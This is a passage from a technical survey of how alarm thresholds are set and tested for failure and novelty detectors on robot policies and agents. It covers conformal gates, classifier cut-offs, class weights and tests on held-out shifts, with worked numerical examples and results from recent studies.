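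Suppose the average score is 10 while the arm approaches an object and 30 while grasping it, the width is 1 throughout, and c is 8. The threshold is then 18 during the approach and 38 during the grasp. If the arm drops something during the approach and the score jumps to 25, FAIL-Detect raises an alarm, but a constant threshold of 38 would miss the drop.

The method was tested with several scores on four simulated tasks, each under ordinary conditions and with a camera that moved up by 10 cm during the run. The thresholds came from ordinary runs only. With the best score in each case, balanced accuracy was about 76 percent in simulation and about 74 percent on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after seeing the results.

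On the real robot, most scores worked less well when test conditions differed from the ordinary runs used to set the thresholds. In some tests, the towel for folding started out crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or the towel for wiping was green instead of white or grey. The policies still succeeded in 52 to 76 percent of these episodes, but some scores raised an alarm in nearly every successful one. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, and the paper suggests that perhaps they should count as failures.

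Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but collecting these runs takes time, and the developers have to know in advance which conditions the robot will meet. The approach also suits only a failure alarm, because a novelty alarm set this way would not flag the change it is meant to detect.

ACTI corrects for the usual score at each step, which has much the same effect as a threshold that changes over time. Both ACTI and FAIL-Detect need episodes with similar timing. If a robot starts its grasp late, the threshold may already have fallen by the time the score rises.

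### A conformal gate for planned actions

A threshold can also apply to each plan before the robot carries it out. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes GLOVES, which corrects the plans of an existing robot policy without retraining it. A gate either lets each ten-action plan through unchanged or passes it to a second model, trained on expert demonstrations, for correction.

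The second model also supplies the score. It normally turns random noise into an expert-like plan for the current camera image, but it can also run backwards and turn a plan into noise. An expert-like plan should give ordinary noise, while an unusual plan should give a noise vector that is longer than normal. The score s(a) of a plan a is therefore the squared length of this vector.

GLOVES then converts the score into a conformal p-value:

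> p(a) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(a)) / (n + 1)

The gate flags a plan if p(a) ≤ α, which is the conformal threshold in another form. Sun and colleagues used 500 calibration scores and α = 0.005. If no calibration score is as high as the new one, p is 1/501, or 0.2 percent; it rises to 0.4 percent if one is and 0.6 percent if two are. The gate therefore flags a plan only if at most one calibration score is as high as the plan's own. The expected false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent per plan, and the measured rate was 0.3 percent.

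To measure detection, they altered the plans of a well-trained policy in four ways on three simulated tasks:

| Change to the plan | Detection rate per plan | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to every action | 100% | 1.00 |
| All actions scaled by a constant factor | 93% | 0.99 |
| Constant offset in one direction of movement | 76% | 0.98 |
| Previous plan repeated | 34% | 0.78 |

The threshold was equally strict in all four cases, but the detection rate ranged from 34 to 100 percent. Repeated plans account for about two thirds of the misses. Sun and colleagues point out that a repeated plan may still suit the situation, for instance during a long steady movement, so these misses may be harmless.

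A better score can raise the detection rate without changing α. When Sun and colleagues ran the model backwards in five small steps instead of one, the average detection rate rose from 76 to 85 percent, while the false-alarm rate was still only 0.5 percent. They kept the single step as the default because it is faster.

Even a low false-alarm rate per plan adds up over an episode. In the longest task, an episode can last 1,000 steps, or 100 plans. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.3 percent per plan would produce at least one false alarm in 26 percent of such episodes. This would be a serious problem if each alarm stopped the robot, but here a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary correction. Missed plans also did little harm in these tests. Across tasks and correction methods, using the gate changed the average success rate by between −1.7 and +3.9 percentage points compared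 with correcting every plan.

The guarantee covers only plans that are exchangeable with the calibration plans, which came from expert demonstrations. If a policy moves differently from the experts, the threshold may flag many more of its ordinary plans. This is intended in GLOVES, since the aim is to make the policy act more like an expert. A developer who wanted to detect departures from the policy's own normal behaviour would have to calibrate on the policy's plans instead.

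### One detector, two thresholds

The choice of threshold rule can change a detector's results more than the choice of score does. In the lunar-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues measured an average detection delay of 271.9 steps out of a possible 334 for PEDM with its threshold at the largest calibration score. PEDM was the slowest of the eight detectors, although it had the best average AUROC. In their later study of transition irreversibility, they set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile, and the average delay was 12.5 steps.

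Besides using a different rule, the later study used six environments instead of one and kept only four of the benchmark's nine kinds of fault. It left out delayed observations and gradual drift, which are hard to detect. But PEDM's average delay in the benchmark was 115 steps even for the fault it detected soonest, so the harder faults can't explain the whole gap. Differences in environment and fault strength may explain part of it. Mittag and colleagues blame the threshold for the delays in the benchmark, because PEDM's scores often stayed below it until late in the episode.

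The delay of 12.5 steps is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random on 5 percent of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps. Some of PEDM's quick detections may therefore be false alarms that came soon after the fault by chance. PEDM raised an alarm on 4.9 percent of normal steps, or about eight false alarms before the fault begins in a 500-step episode. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would usually stop before the fault occurred.

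The largest calibration score is also a less extreme threshold than it seems. With 20 calibration episodes, it is the conformal threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per episode. The lander benchmark had only 30 normal runs for fitting and calibration together, so even if all of them had been used for calibration, the expected rate would have been about 1 in 31, or 3 percent per episode. Much of PEDM's long delay therefore comes from keeping false alarms rare with a score computed from one step at a time.

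## Fitting the threshold with a classifier

Developers who have recordings of shifted runs can measure the detection rate as well as the false-alarm rate and use both to choose the threshold. They usually do this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into groups. Here each example is a score, labelled as normal or shifted, or as success or failure. The threshold is the classifier's decision boundary, the score at which its answer changes.

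### From recorded runs to a cut-off

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect normal runs and shifted runs. In simulation, developers can create the shifts themselves, for example by jamming an engine.
2. Label the data according to what the alarm should mean. For a novelty alarm, every step after the start of the shift counts as shifted. For a failure alarm, there is often only one label for the whole run.
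3. Divide the runs into a training set and a held-out set, keeping all steps of a run in the same set.
4. Compute the score at each step, or take each run's highest score if the false-alarm rate per episode matters most.
5. Train the classifier on the scores and labels in the training set.
6. Feed the classifier a fine grid of possible scores and note where its answer changes.
7. Apply the resulting cut-off to the held-out runs and measure the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and the detection delay.

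Step 3 is easy to get wrong because successive timesteps are so alike. If they are split between the training set and the held-out set, the test data will be mostly near-copies of the training data. The normal runs should also be separate from those used to fit the score, as they should be when the threshold is set from normal runs alone.

Many detectors need the data divided into more parts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a failure detector for robot policies that uses 65 percent of the episodes for training, 15 percent for choosing among versions of the trained detector, 10 percent for setting the threshold and 10 percent for testing. A further set contains only tasks that don't appear in those episodes.

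Developers without shifted data may be able to use a substitute. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), a study of image classifiers, set the threshold with familiar pictures that the classifier had misclassified. In every test, the resulting threshold was more cautious than the best one for unfamiliar pictures.

### An early example

Kumar, Ha and Liu (2017), in *Expanding Motor Skills using Relay Networks*, used a classifier to decide when one policy should hand over to another. One of their simulated robots, a one-legged hopper, has to get up from its back and hop forward. They trained a policy for an easy starting position, then a second policy to bring the robot from a harder position to a state the first could handle, and so on. During a run, a policy hands over once the next policy's value estimate V for the current state exceeds a cut-off.

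Fitting the cut-off requires some runs that fail, so the policy is run from starting states drawn from a wider distribution than it was trained on. A starting state is labelled good if the total reward from its run is higher than the average for runs that did not end in failure, and bad otherwise. A decision tree then uses each state's value estimate and label to find the value that best separates good states from bad.

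The fitted threshold works even if the value estimates are wrong, as long as good states tend to get higher values than bad ones. If every estimate were too high by 10, the threshold would be 10 higher. But the classifier can't correct errors that change the order of the states, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the estimates can be very inaccurate far from the states the policy visited in training.

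The labels also make the cut-off stricter than it may look, because they count a run that succeeds with a below-average reward as bad. When Kumar and colleagues checked the cut-off on 100 new runs, they were more lenient and counted every run that didn't end in failure as positive.

### One cut-off or several

Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability that the step is shifted:

> q(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b)))

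Training chooses the numbers w and b. If w is positive, the probability rises with the score and passes 50 percent at s = −b/w, so there is one cut-off. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also has a single cut-off, but only scores near it or on the wrong side of it affect where it goes. A decision tree with one split tries a cut-off between every two neighbouring scores and keeps the one that gives the purest groups.

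Other classifiers can produce several cut-offs. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian with its own mean and variance to each group, can produce two. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which takes a majority vote among the k training scores closest to the new one, can produce many. So can a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data.

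The ten invented scores from the lunar-lander example show the difference. The normal scores were 12, 15, 18, 31 and 44, and the shifted ones were 27, 38, 52, 71 and 90.

| Classifier | Scores that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| One-split tree | Above 22.5, or above 48 (a tie) |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 22.5 to 29, 34.5 to 41, and above 48 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 28 to 35.5, and above 41.5 |
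| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | Above 35 |

With k = 1, a score of 40 raises an alarm and a score of 45 doesn't. This is hard to justify for a score that is supposed to rise as the situation becomes less familiar. The extra cut-offs come from chance differences among ten numbers, and a larger k averages those differences out.

The tree has a different problem because its two best cuts are equally pure, each misclassifying two of the ten scores. The cut at 22.5 catches every shifted step but has a false-alarm rate of 40 percent, while the cut at 48 catches 60 percent of shifted steps with no false alarms. Which cut the tree uses would depend on how the software breaks ties.

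A second cut-off is sometimes justified because a fault can lower the score. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that plan with a learned model of how camera images change. If a faulty motor makes every movement smaller than commanded, the images change less, and the model's prediction error may fall. A detector with only an upper cut-off would miss this fault.

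A classifier that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Logistic regression with a positive w gives a higher probability to every higher score, so each shifted step still ranks above the same normal steps as before. For the ten scores, AUROC is 0.88 with or without logistic regression. Logistic regression, a linear SVM and a one-split tree can't improve the ranking a single score gives, and differ only in where they set the threshold.

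AUROC should still be computed from the scores or probabilities, not from the final alarms. A cut at 34.5 reduces the ten scores to two values, alarm or no alarm, which creates many ties. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC of these alarms is 0.80, although the underlying scores have not changed.

### A worked example

Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shifted scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. With f₀ and f₁ again as the densities of the normal and shifted scores,

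> ln( f₁(s) / f₀(s) ) = s²/2 − (s − 2)²/2 = 2s − 2

If normal and shifted steps are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is s = 1, where the two densities are equal. The detector then raises a false alarm on 15.9 percent of normal steps and misses 15.9 percent of shifted steps.

If only 10 percent of steps are shifted, a score has to be nine times as common among shifted steps as among normal ones before an alarm is the better guess. This gives 2s − 2 = ln 9, so the cut-off rises to 2.10. The false-alarm rate falls to 1.8 percent, but the detection rate also falls, from 84 to 46 percent.

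Logistic regression has the right form for this example because the logarithm of the density ratio is a straight line in s. It would find the right cut-off in both cases with enough data, but any classifier's cut-off is uncertain when data are scarce. If developers have 20 independent scores from each group and cut halfway between the two averages, the cut-off has a standard error of 0.16. The false-alarm rate is 12 percent if the cut-off is one standard error too high and 20 percent if it is one standard error too low. Since steps within a run are correlated, even thousands of steps from 20 runs may be little more informative than 20 independent scores.

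Now suppose the shifted scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3, and the two groups are again equally common. The densities are equal when

> 8s² + 4s − 4 − 18·ln 3 = 0

This equation has two solutions, s = 1.49 and s = −1.99. Quadratic discriminant analysis would raise an alarm for scores above the higher one or below the lower one. Adding the lower cut-off to the upper one raises the detection rate from 57 to 66 percent and the false-alarm rate from 7 to 9 percent. It also changes the ranking, since a score of −4 now counts as more suspicious than a score of 1. AUROC rises from 0.74 for the original score to 0.84 for the density ratio.

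The lower cut-off depends on the assumption that both groups are Gaussian. If the recorded faults only raised the score, but by widely varying amounts, the shifted group would also have a large standard deviation. The classifier would then add a lower cut-off even though no fault produces such low scores, and every alarm below it would be false.

A shifted group with a narrow spread of scores is more dangerous. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 3, the two cut-offs are 1.17 and 4.16, and the detector raises an alarm only between them. If the training runs contained only moderate faults, the detector would treat a severe fault with a score of 5 as normal. Developers who want every high score to raise an alarm can use a classifier with only one cut-off, or discard the upper cut-off.

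### Class weights and misleading accuracy

Unless adjusted, a classifier's predictions reflect the mix of examples in its training data, even if the mix is different in use. Shifted steps are usually far more common in recorded test runs than in real use. In the lunar-lander benchmark, for example, they would make up 57 percent of all steps if every run lasted its full length. A lander in real use might have a fault once in thousands of flights.

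Making the mix realistic causes a different problem if the classifier aims for accuracy, the share of steps it gets right. The table shows the most accurate cut-off in the example with equal standard deviations:

| Shifted steps | Cut-off | False-alarm rate per step | Detection rate per step | Accuracy | Accuracy without any alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50% |
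| 10% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 9.7% | 99.05% | 99% |

In the last row, the most accurate detector misses nine out of ten shifted steps and is hardly more accurate than one that never raises an alarm. When 10 percent of steps are shifted, the cut-off of 1.00 catches 84 percent of them, but its overall accuracy is also 84 percent, which is lower than the 90 percent a detector would get by never raising an alarm.

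Class weights solve this by making some errors count more than others during training. Let n₁ and n₀ be the shares of shifted and normal examples in the training data, and w₁ and w₀ their weights. In this example, the best cut-off is

> s = 1 + ½ · ln( n₀·w₀ / (n₁·w₁) )

A common choice is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency, so w₁ = 1/n₁ and w₀ = 1/n₀. The cut-off then returns to 1, whatever the proportion of shifted to normal steps. This weighting treats the two kinds of step as equally common and the two kinds of error as equally serious, as balanced accuracy does.

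To apply the cost rule from the section on what the alarm should mean, developers can set w₁ = π·M/n₁ and w₀ = (1 − π)·S/n₀, where π is the expected share of shifted steps, M is the cost of a miss and S is the cost of a needless stop. If 1 percent of steps are shifted and a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless stop, the cut-off is again 1. With logistic regression, developers can instead leave the training data unweighted and change the probability at which the alarm goes off, so they don't have to retrain when the costs change.

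Weights also affect how much harm imprecise labels do. Often every step of a failed run gets the label "failure", including early steps when nothing was wrong yet. Suppose half the steps with this label are normal. With equal total weight for each group, the best cut-off is still 1, because the density of the "failure" group is now the average of f₀ and the density of abnormal steps, which exceeds f₀ at exactly the scores where the density of abnormal steps does. If steps with this label make up only 10 percent of the data and have no extra weight, the best cut-off rises from 2.10 to 2.42. Imprecise labels also distort the test. At a cut-off of 1, the measured detection rate would be 50 percent, although the detector catches 84 percent of the abnormal steps.

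### Several scores at once

With two scores, logistic regression draws a straight line instead of choosing a point:

> alarm if w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + b ≥ 0

A very high value of one score can then make up for a low value of the other, which is impossible under FIPER's rule. The weighted sum is effectively a new score that can rank situations better than either of its parts, so training can now raise AUROC. Hogeweg (2024) found in *COOD* that a learned combination of novelty scores did significantly better than the best single score on images both close to and far from the training data.

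A classifier can also use the whole episode so far as its input. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts safety violations from the values a policy assigns to its possible actions. It divides each value by a constant and rounds up, then treats states with the same rounded values as one abstract state. In CartPole, this reduces 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 abstract ones. A list of 1,659 ones and zeros records which abstract states have occurred so far in an episode, and a random forest uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will become unsafe.

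SMARLA can raise its alarm when this probability reaches a threshold, or when the upper or lower end of a confidence interval does. The interval extends 1.96·σ/√m on each side of the probability, where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. With σ = 0.3 and m = 100, for example, the upper end reaches a threshold of 50 percent when the probability is about 44 percent. Using the upper end therefore gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The interval shrinks as developers add trees, even without new data, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the prediction is in an unfamiliar situation.

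Zolfagharian and colleagues had 2,200 training episodes for CartPole, of which 215 were unsafe, and 4,000 for a highway driving task, of which 222 were unsafe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore have been about 90 percent accurate on the CartPole data and 94 percent accurate on the highway data.

### SAFE: a classifier on the policy's internal values

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) monitors vision-language-action policies without a hand-made score. A small neural network learns to predict failure from the values in the policy's last layer at each step, just before the policy turns them into an action.

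There are two versions. SAFE-MLP uses a two-layer network g that looks at one step at a time. It converts the output for each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up over the run:

> s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e_t is the policy's internal values at step t, and σ is the sigmoid function from logistic regression, which produces a probability. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network and outputs one number between 0 and 1 at each step. Both are trained on successful and failed runs, with one label per run and the two groups weighted by inverse frequency.

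In SAFE, Gu and colleagues use a classifier's output as the score. They use successful runs to set a threshold that changes over time, much as FAIL-Detect does, instead of using the classifier's own boundary. SAFE therefore needs labelled failures to learn the score, but only successes to set the threshold.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on three policies in LIBERO, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and on a fourth policy in another simulator, SimplerEnv. In LIBERO, they kept three of the ten tasks out of training. Runs there end as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, they compared the runs of each task only up to the length of its shortest run.

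The table shows AUROC per episode, averaged over the four combinations of policy and simulator. STAC-Single is a version of STAC that compares one old plan with one new one. Its average leaves out one policy that doesn't plan ahead. The distance-based detectors also used failed runs, since their score is the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones.

| Detector | Tasks in training | New tasks |
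|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| STAC-Single | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Much of SAFE's lead on new tasks comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP scored 0.85 and the best competing method scored 0.75. Each SimplerEnv test used only one new task for each of two robots. On the three LIBERO policies, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the cosine nearest-neighbour detector.

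Gu and colleagues also tested SAFE on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each. SAFE-MLP was again the best detector, but no detector's AUROC exceeded 0.64 on new tasks. In plots of the policy's internal values, successes and failures overlapped much more than in simulation. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

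### ActProbe: a classifier on the planned movements

Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *ActProbe* (2026) that a policy's internal values mix information about its behaviour with the appearance of the scene, and that a small classifier therefore learns too much about the tasks it trained on. Their detector uses only the planned actions and computes two numbers each time the policy replans. One is the average squared difference between the old and new plans over the steps they share. The other is the overall size of the planned movements, which may grow when the policy makes large corrections.

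A recurrent network receives both numbers and the time elapsed. Its memory starts from a numerical encoding of the written task description, so the same amount of replanning can mean different things in different tasks. A second small network uses this memory and the latest inputs to output a probability of failure. Passing the latest inputs directly to this second network is meant to make the detector respond to sudden changes as well as slow ones.

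As in SAFE, every step of a run gets the label of the run's outcome. The alarm goes off when the highest probability so far passes a conformal threshold. Huang and colleagues calculate this threshold from successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 15 percent per episode. They use the same validation runs to decide when to stop training, so the threshold may be slightly too low for new runs.

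They trained each detector on 50 episodes per task and measured AUROC over the first quarter of each run, since an early warning is more useful. On new tasks, the results were:

| Policy and simulator | STAC-Single | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | – | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
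| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

ActProbe averages 0.74, compared with 0.65 for SAFE-MLP. On tasks from training, the two are nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.76. The LIBERO results may be somewhat too high for both. If a quarter of a failed run lasts longer than a quarter of a successful one, the difference helps a detector that uses elapsed time, like ActProbe, or one that adds up its score over time, like SAFE-MLP.

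ActProbe's performance depends heavily on the task description. For tasks that involve opening doors and drawers, its AUROC was 0.83 with the correct description and 0.71 for a version without descriptions. When Huang and colleagues supplied a description from an unrelated kind of task, the AUROC fell to 0.49, which is no better than chance.

They also moved the detector from simulation to a real humanoid robot without further training, and tested it on picking up a yellow pear and a milk carton. A trial counted as correct if the detector raised an alarm in a failed run or stayed silent in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials, SAFE-MLP in 5 and STAC-Single in 1. Always raising an alarm would have been correct in every failed run, and never raising one would have been correct in every successful run, so one of these two rules would have been correct in at least 12 trials.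 ActProbe did better than the other two detectors, but these results do not show that its alarms were useful on the real robot.

Other recent work also tests on new tasks. For example, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) holds out some tasks in two simulators and on a real robot arm.

### How much the choice of classifier matters

There is little direct evidence on which classifier works best for a given policy score. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared a random forest with nearest neighbours and decision trees for SMARLA and found the forest most accurate, but they give the figures only in their replication package. Their classifiers also took a long list of abstract states as input, which gives a forest more features to split on than a single score would.

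Image classification offers a loose parallel. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2021) detected unusual pictures from a classifier's output probabilities. They first used an isolation forest, which needs no labels, and then got better results with gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees from labelled examples. The improvement may come from the labels as much as from the type of classifier.

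SAFE's results allow a closer comparison because the distance-based detectors and the two neural networks all used the same policies' internal values and the same labelled runs. Their AUROCs differed by only 0.02 on tasks seen in training but ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 on new tasks. A developer who compared them only on the training tasks would have had almost no reason to prefer one over another.

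Huang and colleagues varied the classifier and the signal separately, using π₀.₅ in RoboCasa. The table shows AUROC over the first quarter of a run for detectors that measure differences between plans by squared distance:

| Signal | Classifier | Tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several plans drawn at each step | None | 0.611 | 0.684 |
| Several plans drawn at each step | Feed-forward network | 0.625 | 0.682 |
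| Successive plans | Feed-forward network | 0.643 | 0.705 |
| Successive plans | Recurrent network | 0.681 | 0.696 |
| Successive plans | ActProbe's combination | 0.697 | 0.721 |

Adding a feed-forward network, which has no memory, barely changed the results for the first signal. Memory helped on tasks from training but not clearly on new ones. How the signal was measured made a larger difference. When Huang and colleagues kept ActProbe's combination of networks but replaced squared distance with FIPER's action entropy, AUROC on new tasks fell from 0.721 to 0.627.

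Li and colleagues found something similar for faults that rotate or scale a robot's movements. Their score keeps only the part of the prediction error that such a fault could cause and discards the rest as the model's own error. They fitted it on normal runs and compared it with detectors trained on labelled shifted runs. Even detectors trained on the same shifts used in the test were competitive only on the strongest ones, which almost any score can detect.

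## Checking whether a fitted threshold holds on new shifts

A threshold classifier learns the boundary between normal runs and the particular shifts in its training data. Later shifts may be milder or of a different kind, so the threshold may miss them.

In the Gaussian example, normal scores had a mean of 0 and the shifted scores in training had a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a new fault raises the mean only to 0.5:

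| Cut-off | False-alarm rate per step | Detection rate per step, training shift | Detection rate per step, weaker shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% | 31% |
| 2.10 | 1.8% | 46% | 5.5% |

The false-alarm rate doesn't change, so a developer who checks only normal runs would notice nothing.

Lowering the threshold would help little. If normal and shifted steps are equally common, the best threshold for the new fault is 0.25, which catches 60 percent of shifted steps but raises a false alarm on 40 percent of normal ones. Its balanced accuracy is 60 percent, compared with 57 percent at a threshold of 1. The score separates shifted steps from normal ones much less well for this fault (AUROC 0.64) than for the faults in training (0.92).

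### Holding out whole kinds of shift

A test on randomly chosen steps can't expose this problem, and neither can a test on new runs with the same faults. Developers have to test on faults that played no part in fitting the threshold:

1. Sort the recorded faults into families with a common cause, such as corrupted observations, actuator faults and changed dynamics. Close relatives belong together. If a sudden change in engine power is in the training data, a gradual one makes too easy a test.
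2. Set one family aside and fit the classifier on the others. Choose the class weights, the window length and any other settings without that family too.
3. Freeze the threshold. Measure the detection rate on the family set aside, and the false-alarm rate on unused normal runs.
4. Repeat this for every family and report each result separately, because a good average can hide a family that the detector misses entirely.
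5. Do the same with strength, by fitting on severe faults and testing on mild ones.

The lunar-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues would suit this test, since its nine faults affect observations, timing, actions and dynamics, among other things.

The strength of a shift can affect the detection rate as much as its kind. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) measured how well a detector recognises actions altered by random noise, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores. The detection rate rose substantially with the amount of noise and was nearly perfect for the largest amount. Testing only with strong noise would therefore have greatly overstated how well the detector works on weaker noise.

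Developers can also look for the weakest shift a detector reliably catches. In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers without one class of object, then mixed pictures of that class into new data in growing proportions. In one example, the smallest proportion their detector caught in at least half of 50 or more trials was 7 percent. For the lander, the equivalent would be the smallest loss of engine power that raises an alarm in half of the runs.

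### The image-classification precedent

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed that the usual test can be misleading. They fitted each detector to separate familiar pictures from one set of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on a different unfamiliar set. Seven main collections of pictures and two kinds of random noise gave 308 combinations.

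The most flexible detector was a neural network trained directly to tell the two sets apart. It was almost always right on new pictures from those sets, but its accuracy averaged 68 percent (guessing would give 50 percent) when a different set replaced the unfamiliar one.

In general, the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the training outliers lost the most accuracy. A threshold on a fixed score is less prone to this because only one number is fitted, but it can still lose accuracy. ODIN, which needs a threshold and two other settings, did best on large, varied pictures, but its average accuracy was still below 80 percent.

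### Recent tests on robot policies

Recent studies of robot policies mostly hold out tasks for testing, rather than faults. *SAFE* set its thresholds using successful runs of the training tasks, so its guarantee on false alarms doesn't extend to new tasks. Its detectors also ranked failed runs less well on new tasks.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* measured accuracy at a working threshold on a real robot arm. On cube tasks, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy fell from 0.99 on training tasks to 0.80 on new ones, but on kitchen tasks it rose from 0.78 to 0.88. New tasks can happen to be easier than the training tasks, so a single split can't show how well a threshold works on new tasks.

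A detector that works on a new task, such as one with an unfamiliar cupboard, may still miss a new fault, such as a worn motor, so these results can't replace a test on held-out faults.

### Moving only the threshold

If a detector fails on new data, the easiest fix is to keep the score and choose a new threshold. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested this on language-model agents in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*. The "policy" in their title is an organisation's set of rules, such as an airline's rules on when it may refund a ticket.

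Their detector whitens a language model's internal values, rescaling them so that values from rule-abiding conversations have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. The score is the distance from zero along the 15 directions in which those values varied most before whitening, so it is related to the Mahalanobis distance. The threshold is the score at which the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most on a small labelled set, made up mainly of short, computer-written exchanges.

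Rachmil and colleagues then applied the detector to recorded runs from τ-bench, in which agents handle airline customers' requests over many turns and call software tools. The test had 25 runs that broke the rules and 25 that didn't. They chose new thresholds using small numbers of labelled runs:

| Labelled runs used | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

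By this measure, the original threshold was no better than flagging every run. But the score still ranked the runs well (AUROC 0.87), so a better threshold could recover much of the lost accuracy.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The last figure used fifty labelled runs, and the whole test contained only fifty, so the threshold appears to have been chosen and tested on the same runs. The difference between 0.84 and 0.87 is also only one or two runs.

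The Gaussian example shows why this repair can work. Suppose new conditions raise all scores by 1.5, so that normal scores have a mean of 1.5 and shifted ones a mean of 3.5. AUROC stays at 0.92, but the false-alarm rate at the old cut-off of 1 rises to 69 percent. Moving the cut-off to 2.5 restores the original false-alarm rate of 15.9 percent and detection rate of 84 percent.

A new threshold can't separate normal and shifted steps whose scores overlap, as with the weaker shift above. It also can't help if a new fault lowers the score, because a lower cut-off would then flag more normal steps than shifted ones. Developers can check whether a new threshold could help by computing AUROC on the new labelled data. A new threshold may be enough if AUROC is still high, but they need a better score if it has fallen.

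### Thresholds on an estimated error

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) fitted thresholds without any shifted data and then measured how well they held after a shift. The main models predict quantities such as house prices and bicycle rentals. A second model uses only the input to estimate how large the main model's error will be.

The method needs one threshold on the true error, above which an error counts as high, and one on the estimated error, above which the detector flags the input. Amoukou and colleagues choose both on labelled data from ordinary conditions:

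1. Try a grid of pairs, each with one percentile of the true errors and one of the estimated errors.
2. For each pair, compute the false-discovery proportion, which is the share of flagged inputs whose true error is low. Also compute the power, which is the share of high-error inputs that the detector flags.
3. Discard every pair with a false-discovery proportion of 0.2 or more.
4. Of the remaining pairs, keep the one with the highest power.

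The experiments created shifts by removing most examples of some kind from the main model's training data, such as 80 percent of those above the median in one feature, and then gradually bringing these examples back in the test data. After the shift, the false-discovery proportion was almost always below 0.25, though it sometimes reached 0.4. Power ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, much as it had before the shift.

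The thresholds held even though the error estimates explained less than 30 percent of the variation in the true errors. The estimates only have to be in roughly the right order, as with the value estimates in Kumar and colleagues' relay networks.

The complete detector uses a sequential test to raise an alarm when the running share of flagged inputs becomes clearly too high. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on models that predict income from US census data, applying each model to data from other states and later years. On these natural shifts, the thresholds kept false alarms to 1.9 percent of all alarms, but the detector caught only 48 percent of the harmful shifts.

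The method's guarantee on false alarms requires that low-error inputs wrongly flagged as high-error don't become more common after the shift. In the experiments, this condition held only about half the time, although when it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point. The method also assumes independent observations, so developers can't apply the guarantee directly to successive steps of a robot's run.

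### More varied shifts in training

Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to fit detectors on the widest variety of outliers they can get. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, did this for SAFE. They added runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the data for training the detector, for setting its threshold, or for both. They then tested it under changed conditions, which on the real robot included new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The table shows F1, with failed runs as the positives, averaged over nine threshold settings:

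| Detector | π₀, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π₀, real robot | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
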